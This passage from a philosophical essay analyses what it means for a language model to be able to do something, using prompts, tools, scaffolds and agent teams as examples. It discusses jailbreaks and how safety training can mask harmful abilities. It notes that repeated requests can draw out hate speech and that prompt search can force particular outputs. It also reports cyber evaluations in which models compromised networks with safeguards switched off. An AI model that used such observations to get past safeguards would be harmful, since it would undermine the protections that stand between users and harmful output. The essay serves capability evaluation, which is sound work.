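The right answer therefore has an availability of 60% for the willing model and 30% for the reluctant one, though both models multiply equally well. Harding and Sharadin don't have to accept that this makes the reluctant model less able, because they use availability only to settle which actions are open to a model. Their main analysis then measures how often the model succeeds when it tries, and they recommend reporting separately how often it tries. The hand-washer example is thus an objection to treating availability as ability, and the odd sentence is an objection to treating probability as availability.

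Experiments support measuring the two things separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, which are its tendencies to behave in certain ways. More of a capability always helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. One test question offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle offer is worth the most on average, at $15, so a very cautious model and a very reckless one will both choose badly even if they can do the arithmetic. The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other, and predicted the models' success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

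For some purposes, how likely a model is to do something matters more than how well it does it. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.99% of the time. Its availability for complying is 0.01%, but if people make the request 10,000 times, it has a 63% chance of complying at least once. Harding and Sharadin note that with harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which a model does it may be a concern. Pass@k is a sensible measure here because someone who wants the harmful text can keep asking until she gets it, and will usually recognise it when she does.

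### Responses and the four tests

With full sampling, every complete response passes the possibility test, but most fail the selection test. A model can usually reproduce an exact text that someone supplies, but chance determines much of the wording when it answers an ordinary question. If one of a hundred responses contains the right product, nothing in the model determined that this response would be the right one. The responses may also fail the knowledge test, because the model may be no better than Lizzie at telling which of the hundred is right. If an outside checker finds the right one, the checker made the choice that led to success, even though the model wrote the product.

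Kinds of response, such as refusing a request or attempting a proof, are better candidates for options than whole responses. Which kind a model produces often depends on what the user asks for and what reasons she gives, so these kinds can pass the selection test. A model may also have enough information to select an attempt as a way of giving the user what she wants. The text it then writes is its own doing in the same modest sense as before, since its weights make that kind of text likely.

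"Give the right product" is also a kind of response, but like fording the creek in Hedden's example, it leaves out the risk of failure. On a plain question, the invented model can choose to give a number, much as Jane can decide to ford the creek, but only 2% of its numbers are right. If its options are the kinds of response it can select, they include attempting the multiplication but not getting it right.

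## Prompts as options

The invented model gets 2% of products right with a plain question and 60% when the prompt also tells it to work step by step, though its weights are the same both times. People who test models tend to treat the higher figure as the better guide to what the model can do, and they keep looking for prompts that raise it. Prompts then play the role of options in the philosophical accounts, because one prompt that works is enough for the model to count as able.

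### One prompt that works

Harding and Sharadin attribute the following definition to practitioners and call it the orthodox analysis:

A model can do A if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does A.

The background conditions include the prompting strategy, a procedure that turns each problem into a text for the model. It is usually a template such as "What is x × y?", but Harding and Sharadin allow any function from problems to texts. To count as reliable, the model has to succeed across many problems under the same conditions.

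The definition fits how people think about human abilities. Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, doesn't lose this ability when he is distracted or the light is poor. Similarly, a model may do badly with one prompt and well with another that includes worked examples. The definition also excludes UNIFORM, the random generator, because no prompt makes it reliable at any useful task.

But the definition counts too much as ability. Suppose the strategy works out the product first and then produces the prompt "The answer is 33,815,658. What is 4,638 × 7,291?" The invented model gets every question of this kind right, so by the definition it can multiply, as can any model that can copy a number. The definition also implies that a model that can copy a page can prove any theorem whose proof is in the prompt.

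One might require the strategy to add the same text to every question. In practice, this would prevent it from supplying the answers, because a table of all 81 million products would contain more than 600 million digits. But the text could still contain a method for finding them. How much this matters depends on how far a prompt can determine what a model does.

### What short prompts can force

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this question using ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system through its inputs. They call an output reachable from a given text if some added prompt makes the model continue the text with that output under greedy decoding. They exclude the trivial case in which the person in control writes the output in the model's place, but they allow prompts that contain the output.

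They proved a theorem about a single self-attention layer. Such layers are the parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which information passes between tokens. Take the layer's output for the given text without any prompt, and let d be the size of the component at right angles to the desired output. No prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output if

d > k × γ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the given text and a cap on the size of the numbers that represent the prompt. The threshold rises with k, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. It doesn't apply to a whole model, which combines many such layers with other operations.

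Bhargava and colleagues ran experiments on three whole models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are small by today's standards. They took short passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would force a particular next token. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked highest. When the target could come from anywhere in the ranking, the search succeeded only 46% of the time with Falcon-7b, though some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable, so the true figures may be higher.

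These results show that short prompts can greatly influence the models' output, but not that the models can answer questions. The search started from the target token and looked for a separate prompt for each passage, so anyone who used it to get right answers would have to know them already.

*GenCtrl* (2026) distinguishes reachable outputs from controllable ones. A system is controllable on a set of outputs if inputs can lead from every starting point to every output in the set. The researchers found that current language models and image generators are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether every output of a network has some input that produces it. If every part of a network has this property, so does the whole network, but some weights can remove the property. For example, an attention layer outputs only zeros, whatever the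 input, if one group of its weights is zero.

### A transformer that runs any program

A prompt that contains a method can do much more, at least in theory. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved the following:

There is a single transformer such that, for every computable function f, some prompt makes it compute f(x) for every input x.

A function is computable if some program could work it out given unlimited time and memory. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, so one prompt would be enough to multiply numbers of any length.

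In the proof, the prompt is a program for a simple machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit, or halt. The transformer, which has a vocabulary of 23 tokens, runs the program by writing out each step, and it uses the earlier steps to work out what is now on the tapes. Earlier work had shown that, without written steps, transformers can't tell whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones.

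The proof doesn't work by supplying the answers in advance. A finite prompt can't list answers for infinitely many inputs, and a finite transformer can't store infinitely many functions. The procedures that encode the question and read off the answer run for too little time to compute it themselves.

However, Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer by hand. It attends only to the best-matching tokens, whereas ordinary models spread their attention over many. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and allows any number of written steps. It therefore shows what the transformer design makes possible, but doesn't establish what any trained model can do.

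Later results depend on what counts as a prompt. Some concern "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that such prompts can make a transformer with frozen weights approximate any continuous function, even with a single attention head. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that these proofs construct special transformers that don't behave like trained ones, and studies arbitrary transformers instead.

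For prompts made of ordinary tokens, *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that no fixed transformer can solve every task to any desired accuracy if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially. A simple count makes such a limit plausible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, but there are about 10^315,653 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every string of twenty zeros and ones. Under greedy decoding, each prompt gives a fixed model only one such assignment, so prompts of this length can produce only a tiny fraction of them. The limit is consistent with the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, who built their transformer to run programs and did not limit the prompt's length.

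The results on untrained transformers are the most awkward for the orthodox analysis. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu 2026) proves that a large enough transformer with random weights can almost surely simulate any transformer in a given class if someone chooses the right input embedding. The embedding is the table that converts tokens into numbers, so choosing it is a larger intervention than writing a prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) reports a related result for prompts to a one-layer transformer with random weights. If every such input counts as an acceptable background condition, some untrained networks already have a vast range of abilities, and the work lies mostly in finding the right input.

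### Answers aimed at the task

Harding and Sharadin keep the search for good background conditions but restrict which successes count. Their full definition is:

A model can do A if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing A across problems when the aim of doing A best explains its output.

The restriction excludes coincidental success. Kevin might label every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, or because he is separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where all the forgeries happen to be worn. Harding and Sharadin mention a real example, the older model BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on simple cues, such as whether the two sentences shared many words, and did worse on examples where those cues pointed to the wrong answer.

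One proposed way to find out what an output is aimed at is to vary the input. The output should change if the variation matters to the task, such as a different number in a sum, but stay the same if it doesn't, such as a new wording.

One example of the test uses the question "What is 23 + 34?", to which a model answers 57. In one variant, the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. In another, the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to pick 57. The table lists the expected result after each change.

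| Instruction before the question | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 |
| Output 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 |

A model that adds should change its answer in the middle column and keep it at 57 in the last. The instruction to output 57 fails in the middle column because the answer stays the same. The instruction to pick a random number will usually produce a new answer there, but it will usually do so in the last column too. A single rewording has a 1 in 11 chance of missing this, because the model picks from eleven numbers and may pick 57 again. The tester can also replace the 57 in the instruction with another number, which should change the output if the model was only repeating the number it was given.

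The test also works for the prompt that contains the product, provided the tester leaves the question alone and replaces the inserted answer with a wrong one. A model that copies will then give the wrong answer. If she instead picks new numbers and lets the strategy insert their product, the model's answer will change as it should, even if it is only copying. Harding and Sharadin can therefore give each model the prompt that suits it best, which they consider fairer than using one prompt for all, without crediting it with answers that came from the tester.

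A prompt that supplies the method still counts as an option. If it explains long multiplication line by line, the model's answer will depend on the numbers and not on the wording. By the same reasoning, the transformer of Qiu and colleagues can compute every computable function. One could accept this, since a person who follows a recipe does bake the cake. But a model should get less credit for what it has learned when the prompt contains the whole method than when it contains only "work step by step".

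Random errors cause a different problem. Suppose the invented model never gives the same wrong answer twice to a plain question. If a tester rewords the question and counts a response as an attempt only when the second response matches it, no wrong answer will count. A right answer will count only if the second response is also right. About one response in 2,500 counts, and all of those are right, so the model appears to succeed whenever it tries. Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting the result when a model tries on only a few problems. They offer the test as just one way of finding out what best explains an output, and they also suggest looking inside the model. In this example, a tester could use simpler evidence, since a wrong product with the right number of digits and the right last digit is probably a failed attempt to multiply.

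### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin raise a further problem themselves. Developers often train models on human judgements of which responses are better, partly to stop them from producing content such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually leaves a model able to produce such content but makes it less likely to try. Their evidence is that a little further training can undo the effect, and that users can get around it with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse.

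If the training worked perfectly, no prompt could ever make the model try to write hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, just as Lehrer's man would take a red sweet if he tried, even though it seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin are not sure this conditional is definitely true or false, because their notion of trying is so thin, but they grant that it is true for the sake of argument.

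They reply that their definition can adopt Mandelkern and colleagues' condition that some action available to the model would lead to the behavior in question. No action available to the perfectly trained model leads to hate speech, so it lacks the ability to produce it. But they measure availability by how probable an action is for a given input, so for real models the question of which inputs count returns. If one strange prompt in a billion produces hate speech, someone has to decide whether that prompt counts.

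On Jaster's account, the perfectly trained model also lacks the ability to write hate speech. Jaster holds that a person in a straitjacket lacks the ability to raise her arm because she fails whenever she intends to, and that a person in a coma lacks it because she never forms the intention, which makes her success rate zero divided by zero. If the trigger for writing hate speech is a request, the model is like the person in the straitjacket, because it gets many requests and never complies. If the trigger has to be an attempt, the model is like the person in the coma, because it never tries.

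### Whose prompt it is

A user's prompt is an option for the user, not for the model. It fails the selection test because nothing in the model determines which prompt will arrive, and the model doesn't write the prompt either. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what someone can do with it. For example, an inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware by using a model even if the model can't create malware. If some prompt reliably gets products out of the invented model, a user who knows that prompt can get them. Without that knowledge, the user is in the same position as Lizzie in front of her hundred buttons.

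One could instead treat some of the prompt's wording as a circumstance, like the light in the room where Kevin inspects his vases, but the question itself is more than a circumstance, because without it the model has nothing to answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) makes a similar division, counting temperature, tools and token limits as the context in which a system operates and listing prompting techniques under its inputs.

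In Jaster's wider account, a trigger for doing A is something to which doing A is a successful response. What counts as success depends on an end that matters in the context, which need not belong to the thing that has the ability. A toaster, for example, has the ability to toast bread because its designers made it for that purpose. So a request for a product can be a trigger even if the model has no ends of its own.

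The rest of the prompt can belong to the trigger or to the circumstances. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by getting a model to attempt the right task, whereas an instruction to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. In Jaster's terms, the examples are part of the trigger, and the instruction is closer to a favourable circumstance. The invented model's 2% and 60% are then success rates for the same trigger under different circumstances.

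A prompt that the model writes for itself is a better candidate for an option. Suppose a user asks a plain question and the model begins its reply with "I will work through this step by step". The sentence joins the model's input and may help as much as the same instruction from a user. It passes the selection test if ordinary reasons, such as a request for accuracy, affect whether the model writes it. It passes the knowledge test if the model has enough information to choose it as a way of getting the product right. If the model writes the sentence with probability q, its chance of a right answer is

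0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q

which is 31% when q is one half and 60% when the model always writes it.

A prompt that contains the answer gives the model no advantage if the model has to write the prompt itself. To include the right product, the model must first find it, and without working step by step it does so only 2% of the time. Restricting the options to prompts the model can write therefore excludes answers supplied from outside, even without a test of what the output is aimed at. The restriction also addresses prompts that supply a method, because a model that writes out the rules of long multiplication unaided must have learned them.

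Bhargava and colleagues cite work in which language models wrote prompts about as well as people did, but they leave open how well one model could learn to control another. A model probably couldn't write many of the prompts that their search found. For all but the shortest prompts, the search calculated how changing the tokens would affect the target's probability, and a model has no access to these calculations while it writes.

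### Averages over prompts

If prompts are triggers and circumstances, Jaster's account depends on the proportion of relevant situations in which the model succeeds. But with no limit on length, there are infinitely many ways to ask for a product, and a proportion of an infinite set is not well defined. Suppose infinitely many prompts ask plainly and infinitely many add the instruction to work step by step. We can list all these prompts, each exactly once, in different orders. If we alternate the two kinds, the invented model's average success rate approaches 31%. If we list two plain prompts for each one with the instruction, it approaches 21%, and if we list two with the instruction for each plain one, it approaches 41%.

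Jaster recognises this difficulty for possible situations in general. She suggests measuring how similar situations are to one another and comparing the sizes of the regions they fill, or using probabilities instead. She admits that a suitable measure of similarity is hard to find.

Limiting the length of prompts makes their number finite, but counting them equally gives a useless answer, because almost every string of twenty random tokens is gibberish. A tester therefore has to state how likely each prompt is:

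success rate = Σ P(prompt) × P(right answer | prompt)

One reasonable choice is the mix of prompts that users send. If one user in twenty adds the instruction, the invented model's rate is 4.9%, and if nineteen in twenty do, it is 57.1%. No mix of these two prompts reaches the 90% bar, so the choice of mix doesn't matter there. With a 50% bar, the mix would determine whether the model can multiply, and the model could gain or lose the ability because users changed how often they add the instruction.

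*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) proposes recording how success varies with conditions, rather than looking for an average or a best case. It compares a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight indicators (several tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands) and reporting 62.5% if five of them respond. It also criticises prompts designed to provoke a particular behaviour, because they explore only a small region that people happened to think of.

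What they want to measure is a function:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is a behaviour, such as giving the right answer, π is a set of measured features of the situation, and θ is a set of properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carries. The tester keeps the system fixed, varies these features and records how often the system succeeds. She must define the features without looking at the results, since otherwise "difficult" would mean only "what the system gets wrong". In the earlier results for real models multiplying without written steps, success falls as the numbers get longer, which suggests part of the curve relating success to these features.

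The same approach could cover prompts, with features such as whether they tell the model to work step by step and how many digits of the answer they reveal. The prompt that contains the whole product would then be at one end of a scale, so nobody would have to exclude it by definition. The results for the invented model would include both 2% and 60%. Someone would still have to choose a threshold and a range of conditions to decide whether the model can multiply, but the results would show what that choice involves.

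Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good theory of which features matter. This is a serious problem for prompts, because Bhargava and colleagues found by searching that short strings can completely change the next token, and a survey of sensible features could easily miss such strings. Searching for the best case is still useful to someone worried about misuse, who would want to know whether any such prompt exists.

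Their approach also still needs a stated distribution, because each point on the curve is an average over many problems and wordings with the same measured features. The choice of numbers makes no difference for the invented model, but a real model would probably do better on a sample full of problems like 4,000 × 7,000 than one full of problems like 4,638 × 7,291.

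## Tools, scaffolds and teams of models

A model that writes its own prompt can use only what its weights contain, but a scaffold, the software around the model, lets it use other programs too. With a calculator, the invented model's success rate on four-digit multiplication rises from 2% to 98%, although its weights stay the same. Whether this counts as the model's ability depends on what the scaffold contributes.

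### How text becomes action

A language model produces only text, so anything it does beyond writing requires software, called a scaffold, that reads the text and acts on it. To offer a calculator, the scaffold adds a description of the tool and the format for using it to the model's input. The model can then write a tool call, a short text in that format containing the numbers to multiply. The scaffold pauses the model, runs the calculator and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. In longer tasks, the scaffold repeats this cycle many times, with tools that open files or run programs.

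The calculator makes no mistakes, so the 2% of answers that are still wrong come from the model's errors. It may answer without using the calculator, send the wrong numbers or miscopy the result. If it avoids these three errors 99.5%, 99% and 99.5% of the time, its success rate is 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98%.

A tool call does well on the four tests for an option. The model can write the call at will, though the calculator runs only if a scaffold reads the call. Ordinary reasons affect whether the model writes it, such as a user asking for an exact answer or forbidding the calculator. The call also easily passes the knowledge test, which single digits failed, because the model needs to know only that calculators multiply. Lizzie would similarly know enough to win if one of her hundred buttons were labelled "prize".

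The call is also the model's own action, although the calculator does the arithmetic. Lewis's definition covers results that a basic action causes, so by that definition the model with a calculator is able to find the product. It is less clear that the model is able to multiply. A school that bans calculators from an exam wants to know what its pupils can do without them, whereas someone who needs an invoice checked usually doesn't care whether a calculator was used.

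### Opportunity, control and doing the work

A scaffold can give a model an opportunity it would otherwise lack. A tennis player without her racquet keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, and a model that has learned to use calculators is in a similar position without one. Supplying the missing tool adds to what each can do now, but the player or model still performs the action.

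The comparison is limited because a calculator can multiply by itself, while a racquet needs a player. In that respect, the calculator is more like a machine that fires tennis balls over a net. Nobody would conclude that the machine's owner can serve just because he can use it to get balls over the net.

A lack of opportunity can hide an ability. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with teams of agents, each a copy of a model running in a loop with its own tools. When about 100 agents shared one computer, the engineers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the computer ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Those failures are hardly evidence about the model. The engineers fixed this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine.

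A scaffold can also supply control by keeping notes, checking answers and ordering new attempts. Suppose it tells the invented model to work step by step, which gives 60% right answers, and then applies the digit-sum check to each product. If the wrong answers are spread evenly, one in nine passes. The scaffold asks again until an answer passes, so the chance that the accepted answer is right is

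0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40/9) ≈ 93%

This takes an average of about 1.6 attempts and clears the 90% bar with nothing harder than adding digits. (Real errors are not spread evenly. The check always catches a single forgotten carry and never catches two swapped digits.)

If the scaffold runs the check, the model alone is still right only 60% of the time, and it is the model and scaffold together that multiply reliably. The model could instead write out the check itself and start again whenever an answer fails. If it did this without error, the success rate would still be 93%, and the model alone would have control.

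Finally, a scaffold can do part of the task. To multiply two four-digit numbers, a program could split them into digits, prompt the model for the sixteen single-digit products, and do all the shifting and adding itself. If the model gets each product right 99.9% of the time, the final answer is right 98.4% of the time. Any model that can reliably multiply single digits would do as well, so the program supplies the other skills that long multiplication requires.

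One way to find out how much a model contributes is to replace it with UNIFORM, the generator that draws tokens at random, and leave the scaffold unchanged.

| Scaffold | Invented model | UNIFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the calculator when the model calls it | 98% | About 0% |
| Checks digit sums and asks again, up to a fixed limit | About 93% | About 0% |
| Asks for single-digit products and adds them up | 98.4% | About 0% |
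| Ignores the model and sends the question to the calculator | 100% | 100% |

In the last row the model contributes nothing, so crediting it with an ability would be absurd. The third row shows that UNIFORM is sometimes too weak a substitute. Replacing the invented model with one that has information only about the tables would show how little of the task is left to the invented model.

### A model that always has its tools

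Harding and Sharadin count a feature as part of a model to the extent that every test holds it fixed. This rule applies to tools too. Suppose a company sells the invented model only with its calculator, and everyone who tests it tests the two together. By this rule, the calculator is part of the model, and the 98% is the model's success rate.

If a researcher gets the weights and tests them without the calculator, the calculator is no longer fixed across all evaluations. It therefore stops being part of the model, although the company's product hasn't changed. Harding and Sharadin present their rule as a convention for organising research, and there this result is harmless. It would be strange in a theory of what things are able to do, because an outsider's experiment shouldn't change what a product consists of. The rule also gives the wrong result for the tennis player. Every test of her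 serve includes a racquet, but nobody concludes that the racquet is part of her. We know what is part of a person before we test her, but we don't know this in advance for a model.

Harding and Sharadin handle the company's product better by allowing for abilities specific to a deployment. To assess these, they hold fixed everything the developer controls and vary only what users can vary. Users of a typical chatbot can vary the prompt, while users of some customer-service systems can only choose from a menu of questions. The company's customers can then ask what the model does with its calculator while the researcher asks what the weights do without one, and their answers don't conflict.

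Whether a helpful tool falls inside or outside the system's boundary makes little difference to what the model counts as able to do. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows a calculator outside the model as a background condition, so the model counts as able to multiply numbers either way.

The boundary matters more for features that block an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter, which stops every harmful text a model produces before it reaches the user. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce such text, but the model alone still has it, because the filter is only one of the conditions it could run under. Philosophers call such an ability "masked". A customer may reasonably care only about the product with its filter, but anyone worried about stolen weights needs to know what the model can do without it.

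### What changes when the scaffold changes

The results of evaluating real systems can depend heavily on the scaffold. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed the task at first, but that a cheap scaffold, or harness, then closed the gap. What this implies about the other models depends on what the harness did for them. If it kept track of their progress and had them try again after errors, they already had most of what the task required, but if it contained the plan, their success is weak evidence of their own ability. The difference matters little to someone defending a network, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the unit of risk is increasingly the full system of model, harness, tools and autonomy.

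In August 2026, a team of Anthropic's Claude agents rewrote Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first attempts failed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from the Columbia University lab that hosts the project, adds that they duplicated one another's work.

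The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on and search for results that others had already proved. In the terms used above, Prove2Me supplied control, mainly as a shared memory, and left the mathematics to the agents. Its success is good evidence that the agents' difficulty lay largely in keeping track of a huge project. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, though, because the successful run had a head start. About 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof came from the failed attempts.

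In November, Martin reported a second run without Prove2Me.

| | August run | Run reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Research model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | A general-purpose database |
| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions | None from a researcher |
| Supplied at the start | The theorem in one line | 60 statements, a one-sentence sketch, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
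| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text produced | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |

The newer model may have partly learned to do for itself what Prove2Me had done for the older one, but too much else changed at once to conclude that it did. The 60 statements were the theorem and 59 milestones towards it, and a list of milestones provides some of the structure that the early teams had lost.

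### Conditions in a published claim

Because so much depends on the set-up, a claim about what a model can do should state its conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute often does this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The institute measured length by the time human experts need, and specified that models must complete the tasks with 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

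In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built as its hardest test of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. It also states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

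Switching off the safeguards removes something that would mask the ability, while the absence of defenders and the extra starting access made the opportunity better than it would be at a well-run company. The first condition is largely acceptable to a reader who wants to know what the weights can do, but anyone interested in attacks on real companies has to allow for all three.

The cost of a run is also a condition. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the institute had stopped every run at $150, at most half of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs would have succeeded, and the model would have missed a 90% threshold that it met with a larger budget.

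Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate under these conditions, but twelve runs are too few to tell whether the rate is above 90%. A model with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all twelve runs 28% of the time, and one with a rate of 78% would do so 5% of the time.

Constantin also reports that the models built or repaired some of their own tools during the runs. A tool that a model makes for itself is part of what the model did, so it raises fewer doubts about who has the ability than a tool that a tester supplies.

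### Who proved the theorem

The launch page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours among the models' achievements. Martin credits the same kind of result to a team of 1,000 agents. A person started each project, so the ability could belong to the model, the team or the person in charge.

One reason to credit the model with the ability is that every agent in the team ran the same weights, so any of them could have had any role. An orchestra is different. It can play a symphony that no single violinist can, but a violinist couldn't take over the horn part. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the other 999 agents and the database could count as background conditions for the model. The definition also requires reliable success, and one successful run doesn't establish a rate, although a proof of this length couldn't be the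 result of luck.

One point in favour of the team is that its agents were reliable partly because they checked one another's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the August run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. On the third day, an agent planned a proof that relied on a false claim about certain functions. Another agent pointed out the mistake, and the first checked the objection and dropped the plan. A single agent working at the individual pace of the 1,000 agents would have needed more than three years for the later run, and would have had to keep track of the whole project alone.

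How the team is organised affects which answer is better. The later team had one lead that divided up the work among 999 helpers. When the lead assigns a lemma to a helper, it sends text and later gets a result, much as in a tool call. The assignment passes the four tests in the same way. The lead can write it, can choose among many possible assignments and has reason to expect a proof in return. Assigning the lemma is also the lead's own doing, even though the helper does the proving. One can therefore think of the lead as an agent and the helpers as its means.

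That description doesn't fit a team of equals. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports experiments in which agents cooperated efficiently when they could treat one another as tools, but stumbled when they had to deal with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy. In such a group, no single agent selects the outcome. If anything does, it is the group, through a shared plan that its members follow and revise.

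The person in charge also has an ability, but a different one. In August, the researcher Tianyi Peng gave occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. Nobody at Anthropic wrote any mathematics for the run beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Peng therefore did not produce the proof himself, but he was able to get the theorem formalised by using the model. This ability requires money as well as a model. At the launch price of $40 per million output tokens, the later team's output alone would cost about $80,000.

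The later run had no such director, but people had done some of the work in advance by choosing the 60 statements, supplying the 47 lemmas (which Claude had proved in the earlier project) and assigning the roles. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue. Finding the right intermediate statements is a large part of formalising a proof, and the August team wrote its own. There is therefore a stronger case for crediting that team with the whole task, even though it relied on Prove2Me to stay organised.

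## Policies and retrained weights as options

A model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for each input. Agents that run the same weights, like the 1,000 that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, share a policy and do different things because they receive different inputs. Someone who calls policies a model's options could mean this whole rule, a routine the model follows for a while, or the rules it would have if someone changed its weights.

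### One policy at a time

A model has one set of weights at any moment, and therefore one policy. If whole policies are its options, it has only one option. By Mandelkern and colleagues' definition, the model can then do only what it does under that policy. By their definition of compulsion, it also can't avoid doing any of those things, because it has no other option to try. With random sampling, the invented model counts as able to multiply on the 2% of runs in which it gives the right product, and as unable to on the others.

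One could object that a policy covers every possible input, not just the one that arrives. The invented model's policy covers both the plain question, where the model succeeds 2% of the time, and the instruction to work step by step, where it succeeds 60% of the time. This makes the policy a good place to look for general abilities, but we can apply Jaster's success view to its success rates without mentioning options. A person also has only one complete set of dispositions at a given moment, but she still has more than one option, because her options are the things she could select with those dispositions, such as serving to the left or to the right.

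### Routines that start and stop

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the word "option" a technical meaning in reinforcement learning. An option in their sense has three parts:

- a starting set, which contains the situations in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation while the option runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends in each situation

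Sutton and colleagues give opening a door as an example of an option. The agent can start the option wherever there is a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. The agent then selects another option. A single action also counts as an option, one that always ends after one step. Sutton and colleagues wanted one name for both short and long courses of action, so they dropped earlier terms such as "macro-actions".

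By this definition, a single token is a one-step option for a language model. Long multiplication could be a longer option that begins after any text asking for a product, writes out the partial products and ends with their sum.

Philosophers use "option" differently from the technical sense. In the technical sense, opening a door is available in any situation in its starting set, even if the door is locked, and a robot's designer may write that set by hand. The definition doesn't require the agent to be able to finish what it begins, or to know what the option is good for. "Routine" is a safer name for the technical notion. A routine can also be an option in the philosophers' sense, depending on whether the agent itself selects it.

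The rhyme experiments suggest that language models prepare some words in advance, but a line of verse is short. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for longer routines in small networks they trained from scratch. These networks predict one action at a time, much as a language model predicts one token at a time, but learned from records of movement rather than text.

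In one group of tasks, an agent moves around a grid of 49 squares and has to visit coloured squares in a set order. The training records showed agents visiting six squares, without labelling their destinations. A simple classifier could still identify the current destination from the network's activations, and its confidence rose as the agent moved. The researchers then trained a small module for each destination that altered the activations halfway through the network. When they switched these modules on in the right order, the agent usually completed longer tasks, with destinations in a new order, without any change to the network's weights. They then added a second network, the metacontroller, which was trained without labels to find both the modules and the moments to switch. It learned to switch when the agent changed destination.

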